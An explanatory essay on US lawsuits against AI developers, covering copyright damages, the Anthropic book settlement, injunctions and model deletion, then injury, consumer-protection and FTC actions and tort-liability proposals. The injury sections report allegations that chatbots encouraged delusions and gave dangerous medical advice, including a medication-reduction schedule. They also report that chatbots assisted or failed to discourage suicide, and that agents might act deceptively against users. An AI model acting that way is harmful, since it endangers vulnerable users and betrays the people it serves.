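Past predictions based on this history have not always been accurate. The Ninth Circuit relied on it when it ruled for Grokster in 2004, and the ruling lasted less than a year. A paper from the file-sharing fight, on Consumer Reports' advocacy site (2013), argued that public policy and legal principles favoured protecting peer-to-peer networks. Grokster closed, and in 2010 a court shut down LimeWire, another popular file-sharing service.

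*Copyright and AI* (RightsTech, 2024) reports a speech Samuelson gave in February 2024, when owners had filed only 16 suits over AI. She predicted that the plaintiffs' hardest task would be to prove actual rather than speculative harm. She thought *The New York Times* had the strongest case, and that the difficulty of setting up a collective licence would favour fair use. Her main prediction has been fairly accurate so far. The writers who sued Meta lost in 2025 because they had no evidence of dilution. In *Ross*, however, the trial judge accepted harm to a potential market for training data as sufficient.

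Other commentators were more confident and less accurate. *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases*, Samuelson's article in Communications of the ACM, also from 2024, describes some as certain that the claims over training data would succeed and others as equally certain that training was fair use. Courts have since ruled both ways. In a talk for Stanford HAI, *Will Copyright Derail Generative AI Technologies*, she warned that judges might find the developers' favourite precedents less helpful than the developers hoped, and the Third Circuit found them less helpful in *Ross*.

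In the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria predicted that dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, from The Illusion of More, quotes the passage with approval. Samuelson reads the opinion as predicting that most training will infringe if owners bring evidence of dilution. Chhabria was predicting how other judges will reason as well as what the evidence will show, and Judge Alsup had already disagreed.

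It may be easier to predict when the law will settle than who will win. Bill Rosenblatt, who moderated the 2025 panel, measured how long the law took to settle after each disruptive music technology appeared. File sharing was the quickest, at 11 years from Napster's launch in 1999 to LimeWire's closure in 2010. Eleven years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is late 2033. The Google Books suit took ten years to reach its appeal ruling, and ten years from the first suit by authors against OpenAI is also 2033. The law could settle sooner if the Supreme Court takes an AI case early, since *Ross* went from complaint to appeal ruling in six years.

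## What losing in court would cost an AI developer

Napster closed after losing in court, but radio broadcasters lost too and stayed on the air by buying licences. If an AI developer loses on fair use, the consequences will likewise depend on what the judge orders and how easily the company can work around the order.

### The price of each work

Under the Copyright Act, statutory damages are between $750 and $30,000 for each work. They can rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing.

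A developer that loses a lawsuit owes one award for each novel it copied, whether it copied the novel once or ten times to train ten models.

Copyright exists as soon as somebody writes a work down, but owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. Anyone else has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits. Few people register their blog posts, so a developer that copied the posts would probably owe the authors very little.

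Juries and judges have used most of the range of statutory damages. Class Plaintiffs' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed in the authors' suit against Anthropic, cites a study that found $750 to be the most common award. The judge in the MP3.com case chose $25,000 per CD. The jury in the *Cox* case awarded about $100,000 for each of some 10,000 songs. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic seeks stay of class action suit by Bartz book authors* (2025), the total was the largest award of statutory damages any court had made, but it was overturned on appeal.

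### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, but its $1.5 billion settlement covered only 482,460 works. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its copyright had to be registered early enough for the owner to claim statutory damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the reasons Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Judge Alsup, approved the deal.

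The payment comes to about $3,100 per book before legal fees and costs, roughly four times the ordinary minimum of $750. Anthropic would have owed $362 million at that minimum and $72.4 billion at the theoretical maximum of $150,000 per book. It paid about 2 percent of that maximum.

Much larger figures circulated before the authors' lawyers had compiled the list. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* mentioned a possible award of more than $1 trillion, which would require the maximum for nearly all seven million copies, but added that constitutional limits would almost certainly reduce the sum. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported two estimates of the chance of an award of $100 billion or more, about 10 and 14 percent. The final list made an award of that size impossible.

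In return for the money, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying before August 25, 2025. They kept any claims about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic does later, so Anthropic did not buy a licence. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them within 30 days of the final judgment, unless another legal duty requires it to keep them.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete any models. Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used the two pirated collections to train any model it had released commercially. One class member asked the judge to order Anthropic to delete its models, and another wanted it to stop training on scanned books, but the judge held that both requests went beyond the settlement.

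Several authors objected that $3,100 was too little. Judge Alsup had thought it a very good price. He said damages might have been as low as $1, $5 or $10 a book because Anthropic could lawfully have bought second-hand copies. He was presumably thinking of actual losses, since the statutory minimum is $200 even for an innocent infringer. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books. The owners of 1,802 books opted out and can still sue separately.

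Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was a heavy cost when the company agreed to pay it. Anthropic had raised $15 billion and expected no more than $5 billion of revenue in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*, so the settlement equaled at least 30 percent of that year's expected revenue. The cost became easier to bear in February 2026, when Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round and said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, enough to bring in $1.5 billion in less than six weeks.

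### Why Anthropic settled

On their own, the three authors who sued Anthropic posed little financial threat to it. If they had owned ten registered books between them, a jury could have awarded them at most $1.5 million. On July 17, 2025, Judge Alsup certified a class action, which let them sue on behalf of everyone whose registered books Anthropic had taken from the two collections. Anthropic agreed to settle 39 days later.

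A company that loses a trial can usually stop the winner from collecting during an appeal only by posting a bond for the amount of the judgment. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the company was very unlikely to get a bond for the maximum damages. In its motion to pause the case, Anthropic (2025) argued that class certification put it under great pressure to settle whether or not it was right about the law. It also described itself as the smallest of many companies that had developed models with the same books.

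In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025), Alsup called this a "doomsday calculation" that assumed Anthropic would lose on every point. He wrote that a jury might clear the company and that a large loss would mean "what it did wrong was also big".

Anthropic's fear was reasonable, though. Texaco, which lost the photocopying case, filed for bankruptcy in 1987 when it faced a bond of more than $10 billion in a dispute with Pennzoil, another oil company. A 10 percent chance of a judgment that size is a good reason to settle, even for a defendant who expects to win.

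Authors Alliance (2025) warned the appeals court that class certification would produce a settlement and leave the legal questions about AI unresolved. It was largely right. No appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on the pirated library, which conflicts with Judge Chhabria's approach to downloading. Meta, which faced only 13 authors and no certified class in Chhabria's court, kept litigating and won.

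A class action also needs a way of identifying the owners. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, a third pirated collection, because many of its 196,640 files had little more than a file name to identify them. The other two collections had good catalogues with standard book numbers. Text scraped from ordinary websites would be even harder to match to its owners, most of whom could not claim statutory damages anyway.

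### Millions of newspaper articles

The authors' case against OpenAI covers 212 books, so it is small unless Judge Stein certifies a class. The newspapers do not need a class, because each publisher owns so many articles. In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times asked for billions of dollars.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI argues the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million news works in its training data. The table multiplies both counts by three amounts of damages per work, assuming every work qualifies for statutory damages.

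| Claim | Works | At $750 | At the Anthropic rate (about $3,100) | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,460 | $362 million | $1.5 billion | $72.4 billion |
| Authors' books in the OpenAI case | 212 | $159,000 | $659,000 | $31.8 million |
| News works allegedly used in training | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $19.6 billion | $945 billion |
| *Times* articles, counted singly | 6.03 million | $4.5 billion | $18.7 billion | $905 billion |
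| *Times* articles, counted by daily issue | About 35,400 | $27 million | $110 million | $5.3 billion |

The last two rows cover the same articles. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a newspaper is a compilation of articles. Counting by issue instead of by article would cut the damages for the *Times* articles, which date from 1928 to 2024, to about one 170th. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that they can collect for each article. The Second Circuit, which he must follow, held in 2010 that an album of songs counted as one work because the owners had issued it as an album. That precedent makes it harder for the *Times* to collect separately for articles it first published only in print.

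The age of the articles could also keep the award down. Two-thirds of them appeared before 1981, and OpenAI's examples from the news cases include sports results from July 1941. A jury might choose the minimum for those, but even the minimum comes to $4.5 billion if Stein counts by article.

OpenAI could pay that. It said its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. The authors suing it say it is preparing to sell shares at a valuation of over $1 trillion (Class Plaintiffs, 2026). They also want Stein to hold Microsoft liable for OpenAI's infringement. Jointly liable companies each owe the whole award, so the copyright owners could then collect it all from Microsoft, which had revenue of $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Meta expected to spend more than $100 billion on capital projects in 2026, so a settlement the size of Anthropic's would equal less than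 six days of that spending.

An award near the statutory maximum would equal most of OpenAI's value. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a penalty fixed by statute violates due process only if it is wholly out of proportion to the offence. Appeals courts have since upheld awards of $9,250 and $22,500 per song against individuals who shared music, which suggests that the limit permits large awards per work when few works are involved. Judges would probably apply the limit more strictly in a case over millions of works, but no appeals court has had to decide how much an AI developer could owe.

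### Orders to stop

Until 2006, a copyright owner who proved continuing infringement could usually expect an injunction. The Supreme Court changed this in a patent case, *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange*. A jury had found that eBay's fixed-price sales infringed a patent belonging to MercExchange, a small company. The appeals court held that a patent owner who won should get an injunction except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court disagreed without a dissent and required the owner to show four things:

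1. it has suffered an injury that a court cannot repair later;
2. money would not be adequate compensation;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Court noted that it had also refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases. The Second Circuit adopted the test for copyright in 2010. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three others, added that damages may be enough when an invention is a small part of a product and its owner is using the threat of an injunction for leverage in negotiations. The trial judge refused MercExchange an injunction again in 2007, and eBay kept its fixed-price sales.

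The test makes it harder for owners who rely on lost licence fees to get an injunction. A newspaper that sells training licences has good evidence of market harm under *Texaco*, but the same evidence suggests that money would compensate the newspaper. Market dilution is a better basis for an injunction because it is hard to measure how many readers an author has lost.

OpenAI also has evidence against that kind of injury. An economist it hired found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites less, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The *Times* also passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its staff use OpenAI's models. It would be hard to persuade a judge that such a widely used service needed to shut down immediately.

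Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) predicts that a win for the *Times* could "wreak havoc" on the AI industry's business models. Damages could do that, but a broad injunction seems unlikely. In 2025, Judge Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics, finding the request too broad and the evidence of irreparable harm too weak. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, expects copyright owners to have more success with narrower measures, such as output filters. A court could also order a developer to leave the winner's works out of future training, which would do the developer little harm if only a few publishers had won.

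### Deleting a model

The Copyright Act lets a court order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies in a final judgment. The order can also cover moulds, master tapes and other articles that could be used to make more copies. In its original complaint, the *Times* asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that included its work.

A court would first have to decide whether a model falls within this part of the Act. If a model can reproduce a book nearly word for word, the book's copyright owner can reasonably compare the model to a master tape. That argument is strong for the first *Harry Potter* novel and weak for most newspaper articles. OpenAI says that even the publishers' most aggressive tests, using more than 250 million prompts, extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles.

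The best argument for deletion is that a company shouldn't keep what it made by infringing. If the company only has to pay afterwards, the court in effect forces an owner who refused to sell a licence to sell one at a price the court sets. The US Federal Trade Commission required deletion for this reason in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, which had to delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

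The best argument against destroying a model is that it would be disproportionate. If the 10.8 million news works averaged 1,000 words, they would make up about 0.1 percent of a training set of ten trillion words. Deleting the model would destroy what it had learned from the other 99.9 percent, and its users would lose it. Under the Copyright Act, a court "may" order destruction, so a judge could require a royalty or a filter instead.

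The argument from proportion seems much weaker for a product such as a music generator trained mainly on the plaintiffs' recordings than for a general chatbot. The infringing works would account for most of such a model's value, and the public would lose much less if the company withdrew it.

Deletion might also achieve little by the time a court ordered it. Developers use older models to write and grade training material for newer ones, so the newer models would keep some of what a deleted model had learned. A judge who wanted to extend the order to those newer models would have to decide how much of each one came from the infringing model, and there is no established way to do that.

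### Buying, licensing and removing works

Anthropic started buying printed books in bulk and scanning them in the spring of 2024, before the authors sued. If buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $20, seven million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Any developer that accepts Alsup's reasoning can avoid repeating Anthropic's mistake by buying books instead of pirating them. If a judge decided that training itself was unfair, buying books would not help, and the developer would need licences or other text.

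Licensing newspaper articles costs far less than paying statutory damages for them, but this is not clearly true of books. Amazon reportedly pays the *Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year to use its journalism. If each of the newspaper's articles counted as a separate work, the minimum damages would be about 200 times that annual fee. At the $5,000 that HarperCollins offered for each title, the books in the Anthropic settlement would have cost $2.4 billion to license, more than Anthropic paid to settle.

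The *Times* spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, PPC Land reports, or roughly $4,000 each. Amazon's fee covers about 1 percent of the total cost. Publishers can accept such a fee because they also earn money from readers and advertisers, but it would not fund a newsroom if chatbots took those readers away.

OpenAI's $1 billion deal with Disney is a poor guide to the price of training data. The $1 billion was an investment that Disney had agreed to make in OpenAI, and the licence covered the use of Disney's characters in videos. According to Law360, authors suing OpenAI asked for details of the deal in January 2026, as evidence that a licensing market was feasible.

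A developer can also remove an owner's works from its training data and train again. It has to keep training new models anyway, so leaving a few publishers out of the next one adds little to the cost. Removing every copy is harder, since other websites quote articles at length and host pirated copies of books. Removing the works from a finished model is harder still. Researchers have methods for removing particular text, but it can often be recovered afterward.

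The cost of retraining depends on how much material a court bars the developer from using. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which is small compared with the sums in the news cases. If a ruling covered so many owners that the developer ran short of good text, it would lose more from having a worse model than from paying to retrain.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

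To measure what happens when developers avoid unlicensed works, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The text came from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. All of it was either out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

Comma is a pair of small language models with seven billion parameters each. One was trained on one trillion *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model processes, and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text. They did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because their training collection had few personal blogs and hobby sites.

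This is good evidence that a small model does not need unlicensed books. But Comma only matched models about two years old, and the strongest models of 2025 were far ahead of it. Most of that gap probably reflects size and training methods rather than the licences. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

At about four bytes per token, eight terabytes is around two trillion tokens. A developer that wanted 15 trillion would have to repeat the text, generate more with another model or buy it. A court that barred training on unlicensed text would probably slow a frontier developer without stopping it, though two small models are too little evidence to estimate by how much. The setback would be smaller if the developer could keep using its existing models to generate training text.

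### Years in court, months between models

*Ross* took more than six years to reach an appeal ruling, and the authors suing OpenAI have waited more than three years for a first ruling on fair use. The Anthropic case was unusually quick, reaching a fair use ruling in ten months and a settlement in a year, but the last payment is not due until September 2027.

Anthropic released seven versions of Claude between March 2023 and mid-2025, or one every four or five months. At that pace, a developer would release about 16 versions during a lawsuit as long as *Ross*. An order to delete the models in dispute would mostly affect models the company had already replaced.

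Other cases are moving no faster. The artists who sued Stability AI have a hearing listed for February 2027, four years after they filed suit, according to a calendar that ChatGPT Is Eating the World published in April 2026. A trial and an appeal could add several more years.

Delay doesn't reduce damages, and by the time a company has to pay, it may be much richer or it may have failed. If a developer copied the same works again after a final judgment, it could hardly deny that the infringement was wilful, and the owner could ask for up to $150,000 for each work in a new suit. The main way owners could act faster than developers release models is a preliminary injunction, the order that closed Napster before any trial, but it has been harder to get since *eBay*.

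### Who can afford the licences

Statutory damages are not lower for smaller defendants. A start-up that copied the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would face the same $362 million minimum as Microsoft. Fixed-sum licences also weigh more heavily on small companies, since a company with a thousand customers pays as much for a newspaper's archive as one with a billion. Publishers may also prefer to negotiate with a few large buyers.

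Losing in court could benefit large developers. If every company had to license its books at $5,000 each, the $2.4 billion bill would be a modest expense for Microsoft but would keep out most new competitors. Early digital music companies faced a similar barrier when record companies demanded large advance payments. Large developers still have reasons to fight, because they have already copied the works and would owe the most for past copying.

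The form of the licence could reduce large developers' advantage over small ones. ASCAP charged radio stations a share of their income, so a small station paid less than a network for the same songs. A collective licence for training data could work the same way, with a start-up paying little until it had customers. Openly licensed collections such as the Common Pile also help small developers, because anyone can use them for free. In the HarperCollins and News Corp deals, by contrast, each publisher negotiated its own price with a very large company.

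## Lawsuits over injury and deception

The copying cases are a weak guide to suits over injury, which follow different rules and have their own history. Copyright owners usually want payment, so a technology can often continue after its maker loses in court, once somebody buys a licence. Parents whose child died after talking to a chatbot have nothing to license, and while they may want compensation, many also want the company to change the product.

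Most of those rules are state law. Under *product liability*, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, often even if the company was careful. A bad design or a missing warning can make a product defective. *Negligence* requires the injured person to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. *Consumer protection* laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A state attorney general can enforce them, usually by asking a court for a penalty for each violation and an order to stop.

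Sony and Cox escaped liability because their products had many lawful uses, but that rule is part of copyright law. A carmaker is liable if the brakes fail, even though almost every car journey is lawful.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Google had rehired the founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia asked for damages and for an order barring the company from training its models on her son's data.

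The defendants argued that the chatbots' words were speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech, because the defendants had not explained why it should be.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and a mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing lost her case on that ground. Conway separated what the characters said from how the company had designed the app, so Garcia could sue over design choices such as the lack of age checks or characters built to seem human.

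Conway also let the claims against Google proceed, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app and aided the app maker's wrongdoing. A developer that provides the model behind another firm's chatbot could face the same claims. However, she was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support the claims.

No jury ruled on these claims. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, as AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported.

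The company had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 and start checking ages, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reported that a lawyer for the families said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. The Kentucky Attorney General, who also sued, was less satisfied because minors could still use other features, including one that let them set up romantic stories between chatbots.

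### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's own filings described the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, so these accounts do not support the conclusion that injury suits destroyed the company.

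Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The lawsuits probably hastened a failure that would have happened anyway.

The chatbots will probably remain available after the company is gone. An investment firm's new subsidiary has bid more than $32 million for the platform and its models, and Disney has bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The subsidiary plans to keep the service running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. A hearing on both sales is scheduled for December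 7 and 8.

The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer will get the product without taking on the lawsuits over what it did. Attorneys general from 42 states have tried to block the sale on the separate ground of children's privacy, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. They say 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belong to minors.

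### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They sought damages and an order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, end conversations about methods of self-harm and undergo quarterly independent audits. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

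About a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and it later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter rules to minors. The Raines got part of what they wanted without a ruling. OpenAI was also under pressure from 44 attorneys general, who had written to chatbot companies about children's safety the day before the suit.

Other families have since sued. One of the lawsuits filed in October 2026 concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs. In a separate case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Many of the California cases are now proceeding together.

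Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the eight October complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

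A state that sues OpenAI for deception avoids the hardest question in the Raines' case, whether a chatbot caused a death. It generally has to prove only that the company's claims about safety would mislead people. But a company can stop deceiving customers by changing its advertising without changing the model. State consumer laws also cover unfair practices, which gives the attorneys general a better basis for demanding changes to the design.

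Some allegations go beyond harm to users. The complaints cite the risk that AI agents will commit computer crimes or act deceptively against a user's wishes, and Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. That count is much closer to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers than anything in the copyright cases.

Nine state courts could reach nine different results, so OpenAI has a strong reason to settle with all the states at once. Bernard and Hendrix compare the suits to the states' case against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which Meta settled in August 2026. Meta also settled with a private plaintiff during jury selection in a Los Angeles trial (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap's settlements then ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). YouTube had settled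 a Florida teenager's suit in June (Mion, 2026, *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction*). Settlements can change products, but they set no precedent for later cases.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has not sued Anthropic or OpenAI. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, Axios reported that month.

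The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. But it can get an order that governs the company's conduct for years, and seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a privacy order from 2012. Such an order could require a developer to test its models in a particular way before releasing them, which no copyright ruling would do.

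### Asbestos and tobacco

Injury suits, unlike copyright suits, have helped end an entrenched product. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker, Clarence Borel, against companies that had not warned him about asbestos. The RAND Corporation, a policy institute, later counted about 730,000 claimants by 2002 and estimated that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt by 2004. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar spent, and most of the rest went to lawyers.

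American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 15,000 in 2000. Lawsuits and workplace safety rules both contributed to the decline. It happened without a general ban, because a court struck down most of the government's 1989 ban in 1991.

Cigarette makers did much better for a long time. Smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994 and won only two verdicts, and higher courts overturned both. Juries tended to blame the smokers. The states changed the argument in the 1990s by suing for the cost of treating sick smokers on public health insurance, and leaked documents revealed how much the companies had known. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters.

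The companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents almost immediately, so smokers paid much of the bill. Cigarettes remained legal, but sales fell by more than half over the next two decades, partly because of the higher price and partly because of taxes and smoking bans. The attorneys general suing OpenAI are using a similar strategy, since it is harder to blame a state for a user's choices than to blame the user.

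### Industries that Congress shielded

Congress has protected other industries from injury suits, sometimes before anybody had been hurt.

| Industry and year | The problem | What Congress did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Insurers offered $60 million of cover; a government study put the worst property damage at $7 billion | Capped liability at $560 million, with the government covering $500 million | Reactor owners now share a pool of about $16 billion |
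| Childhood vaccines, 1986 | More than 200 suits a year over one vaccine; two of its three American makers stopped selling it | Set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that pays without proof of fault | The fund has paid more than $5 billion |
| Small aircraft, 1994 | Yearly sales had fallen from about 17,800 in 1978 to about 930 | Barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old | Sales reached about 2,800 in 2000 |
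| Guns, 2005 | More than 30 cities and counties had sued | Barred most suits over crimes committed with guns | Some suits over marketing survive; one brought a $73 million settlement in 2022 |

Asbestos and tobacco companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. In 1997 the cigarette makers offered to pay $368.5 billion in return for limits on future suits, but the Senate dropped the bill that grew out of the deal. A plan to replace asbestos suits with a $140 billion fund failed in the Senate in 2006.

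The threat of losing something Congress wanted explains the difference better than how widely people used the product. Power companies would not build reactors without a cap on liability, vaccine makers were leaving the market, and the aircraft maker Cessna had stopped making its small piston planes in 1986. Cessna started again after the 1994 law passed, although recessions and a glut of used aircraft had also hurt sales. About a quarter of American adults still smoked in 1998, but nobody in Congress feared a shortage of cigarettes. The asbestos and tobacco companies had also hidden known dangers, and by the time they asked for help they faced a very large number of sick people.

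This explanation doesn't fit guns well, because guns weren't in short supply either. Gun makers had a powerful lobby and could argue that cities were blaming them for other people's crimes.

AI developers share traits with both groups. The federal government already treats AI as essential to national security, and a developer could threaten to withhold its best models from states with strict liability rules. But the state suits accuse OpenAI of hiding known dangers, as the tobacco companies did. A liability shield would be easiest to get before those claims are proved. It might come with a fund for victims, as the vaccine shield did, but the laws on aircraft and guns created none.

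### Using injury law against catastrophe

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use *tort law*, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence and product liability, to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He set out the plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An AI developer keeps the profits from a risky model, while the public bears most of the danger. Weil thinks developers would take more care if they expected to pay for the harm their models cause.

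Negligence law is poorly suited to harm from advanced models, because the injured person has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and nobody may know how to make a powerful model safe. Weil therefore proposes that courts treat training and releasing such models as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, like blasting with explosives. The developer would then pay for the harm however careful it had been.

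The worst harms would exceed what any company could pay. If a model helped someone kill a million people, the developer would go bankrupt, and any damages beyond that point would make no difference to it. To address this, Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. Courts would add them in smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have caused a disaster.

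Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with $1 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident with $5 million of damage. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. If the smaller accident happened, a court would add $100 million in punitive damages. Before releasing the model, the developer would therefore face $10 million in expected punitive damages, equal to the expected cost of the disaster.

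Another objection is that courts act only after harm has occurred. Weil replies that liability is meant to change what companies do beforehand, because they can foresee having to pay damages. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. An insurer would have to judge the risk before release, and a developer that could not get coverage could not release the model.

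The evidence on whether companies anticipate liability is mixed. Anthropic settled with authors because it feared a huge award. But Character.AI and OpenAI added their main protections for teenagers only after children had died and families had sued, and asbestos companies kept selling their product for decades after they knew it was dangerous.

The plan also faces legal obstacles. States generally allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so courts or legislatures would have to change that rule. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 20 times. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the potential harm was much larger than the actual harm.

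The hardest problem is probably that a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts disagree about that chance by far more than a factor of ten. If the jury in the example thought the chance was 1 in a million, the punitive award would fall from $100 million to $10 million. The method also requires a small accident to happen first, and a disaster might happen without one.

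Insurance would cover that last case if insurers were willing to sell it. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. When the nuclear industry had similar trouble getting insurance in 1957, Congress capped what the industry would owe. An insurance requirement for AI could end the same way, with the public bearing the largest risks.

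### Proposals to override state law

Weil's plan and the suits against OpenAI both depend on state courts being free to develop the law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and to stop states penalising developers for what other people do with their models. The proposal would have let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud.

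A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that month would have replaced state rules on catastrophic AI risk but also let people sue developers for defective design. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress to override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

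A federal law aimed only at state AI statutes would remove measures such as California's 2025 act on companion chatbots, which lets injured users sue, but would leave injured people's ordinary negligence and product liability claims alone. A broader clause could remove those claims without mentioning them. For example, a federal law on cigarette advertising barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" about smoking and health. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this blocked some smokers' suits for damages as well as state regulations, because damages also force a company to change its conduct.
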